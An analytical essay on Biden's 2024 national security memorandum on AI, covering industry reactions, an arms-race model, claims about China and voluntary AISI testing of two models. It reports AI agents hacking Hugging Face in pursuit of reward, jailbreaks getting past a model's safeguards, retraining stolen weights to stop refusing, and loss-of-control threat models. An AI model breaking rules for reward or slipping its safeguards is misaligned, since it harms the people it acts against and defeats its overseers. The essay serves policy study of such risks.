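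Caleb Withers of CNAS supported the bet. He expected that by 2030 companies could train models with at least 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. He argued that it would be reckless not to prepare for that, even in areas where current models had so far been "underwhelming". His argument rests on a forecast, so the lack of proven uses in 2024 doesn't refute it, but it is a stronger argument for preparing for powerful models than for neglecting small ones.

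Agencies did adopt frontier models. Anthropic later reported that its model Claude was part of mission work on classified networks, through the data company Palantir. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (July 2026) described governments as beginning to use frontier AI for "increasingly important work", including national security. Both companies sell these systems, and neither statement compares them with the cheaper tools that Bresnick had in mind. Still, there is less reason now than in 2024 to doubt that the military would find any use for frontier models. Their adoption doesn't address the complaint that Biden overlooked drones and small models.

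### What the companies said and did

On the day of the release, OpenAI (2024) called the memorandum "an important step forward" and singled out its support for chips, power generation and data centres. The company agreed that these were essential to American leadership in AI, and it also needed them to grow. It said the new Framework could lead to more national security work, such as logistics, translation and the study of civilian harm. It already had projects with the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and with Los Alamos National Laboratory. OpenAI's interest in military sales came before the memorandum. A week earlier, Lazzaro (2024) had reported on its efforts to win such customers in *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military*.

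Accounts of OpenAI's military-use rules conflict. The Washington Times (2025) reported that in 2024 the company removed its bans on working with the military and on using its models to develop weapons. But OpenAI stated on 24 October 2024 that its policies prohibit anyone from using its technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons. The company's own page is better evidence of its written policy that day. The newspaper was in touch with OpenAI about its rules as early as January 2024, so the change probably came well before the memorandum.

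In early November, Clegg (2024), in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, announced that Meta was making its Llama models available to American agencies and contractors working on national security. Llama's published policy prohibited military uses, so Meta was making an exception for the American government. Nick Clegg, then the company's president of global affairs, argued that open models would help establish the United States in the "global race for AI leadership". Meta releases Llama's weights for anyone to download, so it had an obvious interest in persuading Washington that open models were a national asset. Meyer (2024), in *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, made this argument about Meta's motives the day after the American press picked up the news.

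On 7 November, Anthropic joined Palantir and Amazon's cloud business in offering Claude to intelligence and defence agencies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic partners with AWS and Palantir to provide AI models* (2024). Kate Earle Jensen, Anthropic's head of sales and partnerships, told The Washington Times (2024) that Claude would help spies and military officers process large amounts of data far more effectively. The three companies are unlikely to have negotiated the deal in the two weeks after the memorandum came out. The memorandum probably made these announcements easier to defend, but there is little sign that it caused them.

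Trade groups were just as friendly. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association welcomed the memorandum for formally recognizing AI as a national security priority and promising close partnership with industry. The technology trade association ITI had already gone further on safety before the memorandum came out. On 21 October, a coalition it led wrote to congressional leaders in support of a bill to make the AI Safety Institute permanent, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2024). In the letter, ITI and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) warned that the United States might otherwise let other countries write the rules for AI, and asked for legislation before the end of the year.

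Companies had commercial reasons to like the institute. It could help set standards that foreign customers trusted, and it could not stop a release. During the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power* (2024), a reporter who had covered the fight over an AI bill in California said companies seemed very keen to keep their safety commitments voluntary, and supporting a voluntary institute fits that preference. But these companies asked Congress to fund the institute, while companies that wanted no scrutiny at all could have let it lapse with the administration. ITI's policy chief, John Miller, also told Roll Call that testing models within 180 days was feasible. His one question was how the timing would work, since the institute's guidance on testing was due at the same time as the tests.

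Sullivan had argued that safety standards let the early railways run faster. In January 2025, OpenAI's *AI in America* instead gave an example of regulation holding an industry back. It said that Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865 stunted the car industry by making someone walk ahead of each car with a flag and limiting cars to four miles an hour, whereas in America public support helped private companies build the industry. The two examples are compatible, since good standards can help an industry and bad ones can cripple it, but neither shows which kind an AI safety test would be. OpenAI's choice of example suggests that it feared burdensome rules from Washington once it had the help it wanted.

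### Did industry get help without obligations?

The claim is right about safety obligations in the memorandum itself. Companies that refused every safety test could still benefit from quicker permits, foreign engineers and warnings about spies.

Companies did face some other burdens. Biden told the committee reviewing foreign investment in American companies to consider whether a deal would give foreigners access to training techniques, algorithms or other valuable AI secrets, so a developer raising money abroad could face harder questions. An official on the press call also said that the memorandum stressed keeping up export controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them. Those controls cost American manufacturers sales. In this part of the memorandum, then, the government was willing to restrain companies to protect the American lead, but relied on their consent when the concern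 was a dangerous model. This is partly because laws on foreign investment and exports already gave officials those powers, while Biden could not create a power over model releases by memorandum.

The memorandum gave companies less help than the claim suggests. Its public text included no subsidy and no guaranteed permit or contract. Emelia Probasco of CSET wrote that technology companies had been "clamoring" for the Pentagon to change the policies that slowed its purchases. The memorandum gave them a working group instead. They may have benefited more from official recognition, at no cost to the government, that AI companies were, in her words, "a strategic asset that should be protected".

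### When guarding the weights is a safety measure

Defenders of the counter-intelligence measures can reply that preventing the theft of a model also helps protect people from harm it could cause, though the CNAS researchers mostly gave a competitive reason. Drexel pointed out that frontier models take huge amounts of time, energy and money to build but are easy to store, move and steal. Egan warned that theft would make the American lead in computing power "moot", since a rival with the weights could skip the costly training.

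A developer that runs a model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse, cut off a customer and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Someone who steals the weights can run a copy without these controls and retrain it to stop refusing, and nobody can recall the copy. If tests show that an unreleased model would help someone make a pathogen, the developer may decide to hold it back, but that protects no one if a criminal group already has the weights. In this case safety depends on security, as the defenders rightly say. Egan thought that ordinary data centres were unlikely to keep out a determined state without more help from the national security agencies, so the government's contribution could matter.

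The reply doesn't work for models whose weights are already public, because counter-intelligence can't protect a file that the developer has chosen to publish. Chinese military researchers built a chatbot for intelligence analysis and command decisions on one of Meta's Llama models, according to GZERO Media's *Meta's AI is being used by Chinese military researchers*. Meta answered that this broke its rules and that a single outdated model was irrelevant to the global competition. That may well have been true of the model, but the researchers had no need to steal it, and Meta's ban on military use did not stop them. Scharre thought that openly released models were one reason Chinese developers were not far behind the best American labs.

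Protecting a model's weights from theft does not help when a customer misuses the developer's own copy, when that copy fails in use, or when a rival builds a dangerous model. Some defenders would answer that protecting the weights preserves a lead, which gives American developers time to be careful. Whether that makes AI safer depends on how they use the time.

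## Whether a national lead makes AI safer

Biden's memorandum called for both a longer American lead in AI and safer AI, on the assumption that the lead would help make AI safer. According to section 3(a), American technological leadership enables "like-minded entities to collectively mitigate the risks of AI misuse and accidents". If that is true, helping American AI companies is itself a safety policy, and much of the dispute over priorities disappears. The claim is partly right. A lead gives the leading country room to be careful, but it doesn't make anyone act carefully, and the effort to stay ahead can reduce that room by alarming the country's rival.

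### From a lead to safety

The drafters didn't explain how leadership would reduce risks, or who the "entities" were, which could mean allied governments, companies or both. To get from a lead to safety, a reader has to accept five claims:

1. The United States is ahead in AI and can stay ahead.
2. The leader has time to spare, because it can slow down a little without losing its place.
3. American developers will spend that time on safety.
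4. Other countries will adopt the leader's tests and standards.
5. The effort to stay ahead won't push the rival into taking more risks.

The memorandum gives some support for two of these claims. Section 3.1(a) says that the United States has "a head start", but adds that competitors might soon spend more than American developers could match without government help. The memorandum therefore treats the lead as a fact and keeping it as a goal. On standards, section 3.3(a) says that the United States has historically led the world in developing tests and norms as well as technology. The claims about spare time, how developers would spend it and how the rival would react are assumptions, and the public text doesn't argue for them.

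Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a fuller case in June 2024. He wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", since the United States could "cash in" part of it for extra work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the passage and disputes it. Aschenbrenner expected agreed standards to come at the end. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), he thought that once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for safety rules and limits on the technology's spread.

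An earlier American offer of this kind failed. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review by Hatz (2025), includes a study by Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. They argue that rivals can't be expected to find a plan fair if it locks in one country's lead. The memorandum's claim is more modest than Aschenbrenner's, since allies and friendly companies are more likely than rivals to adopt American tests. But American standards wouldn't prevent an accident in a Chinese laboratory if only allies and friendly companies adopted them.

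How much time a lead provides depends on how AI affects AI research. Amadori and colleagues use "dominance doctrine" to mean the view that the first country to build sufficiently advanced AI will overpower all others. On this view, once AI systems can do most of the research, the country with slightly better systems will improve them faster, so its lead will keep growing. Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of a few months might then be decisive. If so, the leader would have to hold back for safety during those same months, while a decisive advantage was within reach. Supporters of the doctrine generally assume that whoever builds such advanced AI will be able to control it.

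Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord, drawing on that history, expects key ideas would leak from an AI project even under wartime levels of security. Rivals would then stay close behind, and a developer who had put off safety work until the last stage would have very little time for it. This is a reason to start testing and safety research early, as the memorandum did, rather than count on a future lead to provide the time.

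### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

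A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds another team winning. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the next team by d. The rival can close the gap only by dropping precautions. To overtake a leader whose safety level is s, it has to set its own just below s − d. It would then win, and its AI would work with a probability of about s − d, so that is what overtaking is worth to it. If it stays back, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the rival values that outcome at 1 − e. Staying back is therefore worth s(1 − e). The rival stays back as long as

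s(1 − e) ≥ s − d, which simplifies to s ≤ d/e.

The leader can therefore set its safety level, s, as high as d/e, up to a maximum of 1, without giving the rival a reason to cut corners and overtake. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

| Lead (d) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |

Starting from the top row, a government can cut the risk to 40 percent by either doubling its lead or halving the enmity. The percentages are useful for showing this trade-off, but they are not forecasts, because nobody can measure the American lead or Chinese hostility on these scales.

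A government might start with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, then double its lead to 0.6 using methods that alarm its rival so much that enmity also doubles, to 1. The risk would stay at 40 percent. If the lead grew only to 0.45 while enmity doubled, the risk would rise to 55 percent.

This complicates both readings of the memorandum. Critics who say that Biden put the race first have to accept that, other things being equal, a longer lead lowers the danger in this model, so a measure can serve both competition and safety, as the drafters claimed. Defenders who see the memorandum as a charter for safety have to account for enmity, which raises the danger. Guarding an AI model's weights may lengthen the lead while causing little offense, but a promise to win the century's competition, such as the one that closed Sullivan's launch speech, does not lengthen the lead and may well increase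 enmity.

Armstrong and colleagues give all the teams the same enmity, but the calculation above uses only the rival's. American caution is therefore limited by how much Beijing would mind an American victory. Washington can influence Beijing's attitude but doesn't control it.

The model also assumes a lead in building AI, whereas much of the memorandum was about using it. If the Pentagon adopts existing AI systems faster, American developers gain no time for safety work, and the Chinese army may have a new reason to hurry.

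In the model, the gap that matters is between the two best teams, even if they are in the same country. In 2024 the leading American labs were much closer to one another than to their Chinese competitors, so OpenAI could be two years ahead of China and still feel it had no time to spare because of Google or Anthropic. Companies may mind losing to each other less than governments do, which would reduce the risk. But more teams mean a smaller gap between the top two. If chance sets each team's capability between 0 and 1, and enmity is 1, the formula of Armstrong and colleagues gives an average risk of 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. They suggest encouraging teams to merge, while section 3.1 of the memorandum directs agencies to promote competition among American companies.

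With the same two teams, the risk falls to 50 percent if neither knows its own capability or the other's. Teams that know the race is close have more reason to cut corners, so frequent official reminders that China is catching up could do harm. The result doesn't count against the memorandum's safety tests, because those are meant to measure how dangerous a model is, which the teams in the paper already know.

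### What the model leaves out

That last assumption is a large one, because developers don't know how safe their systems are, and a team may believe it is being careful when it isn't. Armstrong and colleagues list several possible refinements, including uncertainty about safety, vague knowledge of capabilities, different levels of enmity between teams, and a race that unfolds over time.

They also assume that precautions always slow a team down. Sullivan and Buchanan used the example of the railways to argue the opposite. One participant in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong forum discussion, suggested adding a government regulator to the model and objected that developers may have to make a system safe in some respects just to make it work in the real world. That objection is fair for reliability but, like the railway example, weaker for tests of dangerous knowledge.

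The leader in the model uses its entire lead for safety, because in a disaster it would lose everything it hoped to gain. A company might not, because its shareholders would get most of the profit from an earlier release, while the public would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. Private companies make most of the breakthroughs in AI, as Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* points out. Biden could help those companies get ahead, but he could not order them to use the lead for safety.

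The only disaster in the model is an accident with the winner's AI, so it leaves out misuse by criminals, theft by spies and war. Armstrong and colleagues also leave out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. Governments may have that preference. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind.

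A later model by Stafford and colleagues supports part of the result. Hatz reports that they combined the logic of arms races with that of patent races and found that closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous, which favours a clear lead. They also found that investment in safety can increase the risk if it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner. That finding is awkward for the memorandum's defenders, because Sullivan had recommended safeguards to his military audience partly as a way to speed up adoption.

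### Was China racing?

On 19 November 2024, less than four weeks after Biden signed the memorandum, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress on China, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). This was its first recommendation. The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* asked Congress to fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also recommended that the Pentagon give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in defence procurement. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

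The recommendation contains no safety test, whereas Biden's memorandum has 13 dated tasks on safety testing and research. The memorandum clearly reflects concern for more than the race. The commissioners weren't responding to it, though, since their report covers events only up to 11 October, before the memorandum was issued.

The commissioners said the Chinese state was using massive subsidies to seek "global dominance in key sectors", including AI. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* reported that they also judged the United States and China to be "neck and neck" in critical and emerging technologies, with the leader varying by technology. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised Palantir's chief executive, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI".

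The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the report for evidence of this on the day it came out. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, he wrote that its 793 pages mention AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that the United States build it. He looked instead at China's 2017 national AI plan, which hawks often quote for its goal of leading the world by 2030. The plan aimed for an industry worth a trillion yuan, which he put at about $190 billion in current dollars. One market forecast already put China's industry at $155 billion by 2030 and the United States' at $224 billion. Lovely thought these were ordinary industrial policy goals. He compared the Commission's claim with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet lead in missiles but the Soviets turned out to have only four intercontinental ones.

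Lovely showed that the Commission had not made its case in public, but he did not show that the case was wrong, and he said that China might be rushing to build AGI. The commissioners had received classified briefings and regularly put some of what they learned in a classified annex. The missing evidence could be there, though outsiders can't check. A plan from 2017, five years before ChatGPT, is also a poor guide to what Chinese leaders wanted by the end of 2024.

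The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied to Lovely by citing Steve Hsu, a long-time China hawk who had recently met investors, researchers and officials in China. Hsu found no interest there in an AI arms race, but he did find a "quiet confidence" that China could catch up with any important advance within a few years. This account is second-hand and impressionistic, but it deserves some weight because Hsu usually argues that Chinese technology is about to overtake the West. Gwern then asked what the United States would do with a one-year lead in AGI, since winning would probably start the race it had feared. Aschenbrenner's answer was to do safety work and then make a deal. Neither the Commission's recommendation nor the memorandum's public text includes a plan for that year.

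Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, took the criticism further in a 2025 paper. He concluded that the story of China racing to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", as Rendall and colleagues quote him. He disputed this account of China's aims, but in a passage that Amadori and colleagues cite, he called it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader hold its advantage indefinitely.

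Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces part of the story to the National Security Commission on AI. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it, and many of its members came from the industry. In 2021 the commission warned that China's progress "should concern all Americans" and asked for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending. Its members had an interest in being believed, but the warning could still be true.

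Hawks have somewhat more to cite now than in 2024. Amadori and colleagues note that the head of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, has called AGI his company's primary objective. *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025), in The National Interest, argues that China has learned the project's real lessons, which were to gather talent and fund research steadily. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months.

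Even so, Rendall and colleagues judged in October 2026 that China was not obviously acting, at least in public, as if it meant to reach superintelligence first. They saw nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They added that the United States had not raced consistently either, since it had repeatedly loosened its chip controls and allowed sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China under conditions.

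China is plainly competing in AI, and at least one of its biggest companies wants AGI, but there is still no public evidence of a state programme to reach superintelligence first. Hawks can answer that this hardly matters, because a close follower may decide to race later. The model of Armstrong and colleagues partly supports this, since the leader has to worry about a rival that could overtake it, whatever the rival has announced. But the danger also depends on how much the rival minds losing, which the model treats as enmity. If Chinese leaders don't yet think that everything depends on being first, their enmity is low and American developers have more room for caution than the hawks suppose. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story of a race becomes widely accepted.

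### Whether racing makes the racer less safe

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that a country which drops its safety rules in order to win harms its own security. He calls this bargain the "Regulation Sacrifice". He accepts the rivalry between nations as given and asks whether deregulation would bring the benefits its supporters promise. Those benefits depend on three assumptions: the lead will last, rules slow companies down a great deal, and the added speed is worth more to national security than the lost protection.

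Abiri rejects all three. He argues that because the gap with China is shrinking, a country would be giving up lasting safeguards for an advantage of a few months. He thinks clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty. He expects weaker rules to do increasing damage to security, first by leaving more openings for cyber attacks and mass disinformation, then by making it easier for small groups to build biological weapons, and finally by encouraging countries to deploy AGI that they can't control.

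Abiri criticizes a worldwide turn against AI safety rules that he dates to 2022, and his examples include Trump's policies. It would be unfair to apply his whole argument to Biden's memorandum, which repealed no safety rule and ordered new tests. His point about short-lived leads does apply, because section 3(a) has little force if rivals catch up before anyone has used the extra time.

The two-percent figure is weaker evidence than he suggests. A small difference in scores doesn't show how many months separate two countries, or which has more chips to run its models on. If AI takes over AI research, even a small lead may start to grow. The fast spread of AI capabilities also weakens the case for domestic rules, because a terrorist who is refused by an American model could turn to a foreign one that is nearly as good. Abiri acknowledges that much of the research on whether regulation hurts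 innovation concerns environmental rules. Those findings may not apply to rules that delay a model's release, because car makers could comply by selling cleaner cars, whereas a developer can't sell a model it is holding back.

Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers in racing to superintelligence: the United States might lose, the race might start a war, or the winner might lose control of what it has built. War could start because AI shortens the time for decisions in a crisis and makes it hard to tell who is stronger, and because a government that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage may strike first. They think racing increases the danger of losing control by taking time and money from alignment research and making both sides more secretive. As evidence of this danger, they point to AI systems that knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward, citing reports on the 2026 incident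 in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI is a leading American lab, so being ahead does not guarantee control.

They answer that Aschenbrenner never showed how his plan would work. China would have to refrain from attacking while the United States built superintelligence, and then either accept American terms or be defeated with bearable losses. An American government with a monopoly on such power might also turn it on its own citizens. Above all, he assumed that Washington would want to use its lead to make AI safer, and they see little sign of this in an administration that has said it is pursuing "global AI dominance". This last objection is the most damaging to section 3(a), because a lead is just as useful to a president who doesn't care about safety, and Biden wrote his premise into a document that his successor would inherit.

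They concede that a developer willing to ignore safety may reach superintelligence first, and they cite a survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries in 2020, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The best reply to them builds on this concession. If a careful leader slows down alone, one of these programmes may get there first. That is a good argument against unilateral restraint that gives up the whole lead, but not against using part of the lead for safety, which was supposed to be its purpose.

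The political scientist James Fearon has a more basic doubt about whether anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that is assumed to be beyond what people can now conceive of. He also expects countermeasures to protect nuclear forces even from a very advanced AI. Rendall and colleagues respond that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely. If Fearon is right, an AI takeover and a war over AI are both less likely than Rendall and colleagues fear. But governments would also have less reason to take risks to get superintelligence first, because it would be much less valuable if it couldn't disarm a nuclear power.

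## Voluntary safety testing and its limits

A national lead makes AI safer only if developers use the extra time well, and having outsiders test models before release helps. Section 3.3 of the memorandum gave most of that testing to the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in the Commerce Department, and Biden told agencies that hold secrets about weapons and hacking to help. This section is the main support for the view that the memorandum built a lasting safety institution. It gave AISI a permanent task and strong partners, but companies could refuse to take part, and the memorandum gave no official the power to stop a release. By the time Biden left office, AISI had published results for two models, one of which was already on sale when he signed the memorandum.

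### One model's path through the tests

AISI is an AI company's main government contact for testing a new frontier model before release. If the company agrees to share the model, AISI's staff test whether it can help with cyber attacks, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious actions on its own, or automate the building of other models with those abilities.

AISI leads only unclassified tests. In the published text, Biden assigned tests that depend on classified information to other agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying, and the part of the Energy Department that manages nuclear weapons.

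| Tester | Danger | Setting | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, harmful autonomous behaviour | Unclassified | Two models by 22 April 2025 |
| NSA | Offensive cyber operations | Classified | Able to test by 21 February 2025 |
| Energy Department | Nuclear and radiological weapons | Both | Able to test by 21 February, first results by 22 April 2025 |
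| Energy, Homeland Security and AISI | Biological and chemical weapons | Classified | Roadmap by 22 May, pilot project by 21 July 2025 |

The Energy Department must test the model as the company supplies it and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, which is further training that might bring out more of its abilities. A model that refuses to discuss bomb design may give more help after fine-tuning, so testing only the original version could miss the danger.

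The classified tests of whether AI models could help make biological or chemical weapons were the least developed part of the plan. The memorandum called for a roadmap first, with safeguards to keep the tests from being mistaken for weapons development, since testing whether a model can help design a pathogen could look a lot like designing one.

Other agencies must send their test results to AISI within 30 days of finishing, as far as secrecy rules allow. AISI gives the developer its own findings and suggests ways to reduce the risk before release. It also informs the national security adviser. Once a year it sends the president a summary of what the tests found, whether the developers needed to fix anything, whether any fixes worked, and how good the testing methods were. The Energy Department sends a separate assessment of nuclear risks.

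Under the memorandum, the Energy Department has 30 days after receiving a model to complete its initial evaluation, and then another 30 to share the results with AISI. In the example, the company could release its model on schedule before AISI had heard about a nuclear problem. Officials could tell AISI sooner, but the text doesn't require it.

### Where the process can stop

A company can refuse the testing before it starts. The memorandum consistently describes the testing as voluntary, and even the order to test two models is "subject to private sector cooperation". Section 3.3 sets no penalty for refusing and doesn't require AISI to announce a refusal. AISI only has to "pursue" the two tests, so it could claim to have followed the order even if two companies refused.

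If a developer refuses to let the government test a model before release, the government can still test it afterward. Section 3.3 also covers testing after release, and it required the Energy Department's facilities to be able to take in models with public weights, which can be downloaded without permission. By then, the model is also available to anyone who wants to misuse it.

If AISI or another agency decides after testing that someone could use a model to harm public safety significantly, AISI sends the developer the finding and any recommendations, but the developer can still release the model. Section 3.3 doesn't define significant harm, so a company can't know how much help a model could give with a weapon before the harm counted as significant.

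Officials did have some leverage as customers. Under section 3.3(d), agencies could run their own tests on a model before buying it, and a company that wanted Pentagon contracts might hesitate to ignore a warning that had also gone to the national security adviser. This pressure applied only to companies that sold to the government or hoped to.

On 28 October 2024, four days after the signing, the Future of Life Institute's US policy specialist, Hamza Chaudhry, called for a move from voluntary commitments to "compulsory requirements for safe AI". He described the memorandum as "a critical step" towards dealing with the risks of unchecked AI development, especially in defence and weapons, and praised many of its measures, including the stronger role for AISI and the plans to bring more AI expertise into government. But he warned against a purely competitive approach, and said that the United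 States had to work with its strategic competitors as well as its allies. Without that cooperation, he argued, it would be harder to build the stable international framework that Biden wanted. He also called for officials to carry out the memorandum whoever won the election.

The best argument for Chaudhry's last demand is that voluntary testing reaches only willing companies, whose models may not be the ones that most need testing. But Biden couldn't have met the demand by memorandum, and a compulsory system would need a standard for failing a model, which the testers did not claim to have. In their technical report on OpenAI's o1 model, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warn against treating the results as an indication of whether a system is safe or fit for release. This limitation is a serious objection to letting officials block releases based on such tests, but a weaker objection to requiring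 the tests, since the government would learn something even from an imperfect test.

The voluntary tests of October 2024 were only part of Biden's policy, which already included a legal duty to report under his 2023 executive order. Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) explains that the order required red-teaming, in which people try to make a model produce harmful results, and reports to the government on certain powerful models. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives presidents some control over industry for national defence. Covington thought these duties might not apply to most AI systems.

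That duty ended on 20 January 2025, when Trump rescinded the 2023 order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. His June 2026 order on advanced AI does not require licensing or clearance before release. Biden's voluntary arrangement therefore outlasted the compulsory one, perhaps because companies and a president who disliked regulation had less reason to object to it.

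### What the memorandum added

AISI already had access to new models before Biden signed the memorandum. On 29 August 2024, it announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive their major new models before and after release, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, from NIST, the standards agency that houses AISI. The agreements weren't legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). The senior official whom CSIS quotes as calling the memorandum AISI's "formal charter" also said that AISI had already secured voluntary testing agreements.

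The charter settled which agency was in charge of dealing with AI companies. Previously, a company worried about the information its model could provide on pathogens might have been unsure whether to call the Commerce Department, Homeland Security or an intelligence agency. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024) describes AISI as industry's "primary port of contact", staffed by people who understand the technology.

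Biden also told the Commerce Department to build an "enduring capability" for testing AI models before release. That wording can't bind a later president, but it gives officials a reason to ask for permanent staff and a regular budget. The target of testing two models in 180 days was more modest, because AISI already had agreements with two companies that released models often.

The rule on sharing results was probably more important than the target. Without it, AISI, a small office in a standards agency, would have learned what the NSA or the nuclear laboratories had found only if they chose to share it. Under the memorandum, they had to tell AISI, which also had a regular way of reaching the president. This strengthened AISI's position inside the government but gave it no power over companies.

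### What AISI had tested by 20 January 2025

AISI worked with its British counterpart, the UK AI Safety Institute, on both tests it published in this period. Anthropic released the first model, an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 22 October 2024, two days before the memorandum. OpenAI released the second, o1, on 5 December. The institutes had access to each model for a limited time and gave the developer their findings before the release.

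The testers asked the models questions, had scientists watch the models work, and ran them as agents, which use software tools to complete a task in many steps. The testers' software gave the model a task and a list of tools. The model replied with a command, and the software ran it on a sealed-off virtual computer and returned the output so the model could choose its next command. In the American cyber test of o1, the tasks were 40 challenges from public hacking competitions. The model had ten attempts at each, with up to 100 messages per attempt, and the testers counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. Experts from the NSA and the government's cyber defence agency then read the records.

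| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public cyber challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Improving an AI model (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

These scores come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The clearest advance was in cyber, where o1 solved 18 challenges and the best comparison model solved 14. O1's total included three cryptography challenges that no other model solved.

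The 10-percentage-point gap is less impressive than it looks because the test had only 40 challenges. The institutes estimate the error in a score by dividing the standard deviation across tasks by the square root of one less than the number of tasks, which gives about 8 percentage points for o1's score of 45 percent. However, o1 also solved every challenge that any comparison model solved, which would be less likely if the difference were only luck.

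Other figures are harder to reconcile. The upgraded Claude scored 57 percent at improving an AI model in the first exercise. About a month later, it was one of the comparison models for o1, and the best of those scored 49 percent on a test NIST describes in the same words. Claude's score had apparently fallen by at least eight points, so the tasks or the testers' software had probably changed. The British result for o1 on beginner-level cyber tasks is 36 percent in NIST's summary but 46 percent in the technical report. The higher figure would put o1 level with the best comparison model. Discrepancies like these are common in a new field, but an official who wanted to delay a product would have had trouble defending them.

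On multiple-choice biology research questions, the upgraded Claude did about as well as the comparison models and mostly much worse than human experts. It improved when the testers gave it specialist software, sometimes beating the experts. Similar software helped o1, especially with DNA and protein sequences. The British institute did not publish its biology findings.

AISI also tested the upgraded Claude's safeguards with publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. In most cases they worked. Anthropic received these findings before it released the model. NIST notes that other systems have the same weakness and that developers have other ways to prevent misuse, so the release doesn't prove that Anthropic was reckless. It does show that a developer could still release a model after testers found a problem.

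The public learned the results of the government tests only after each model's release, four weeks later for Claude and 13 days later for o1. OpenAI mentions the tests in its safety report on o1 but leaves out the results.

The two institutes acknowledged the limits of the o1 test. The version they received had trouble using tools and lacked some of the protections planned for the public version. They also spent much less on each task than a person would have cost, so they may have underestimated what a determined user could get out of the model. Neither exercise produced a result alarming enough to seriously test the voluntary system, and nobody found out what would happen if a company disagreed with AISI about a serious danger.

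The memorandum set the AI Safety Institute (AISI) a target of testing two models before their public release. Only OpenAI's o1 could count towards it, because the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already public when Biden signed the memorandum. AISI still had three months left to test another model when Trump took office.

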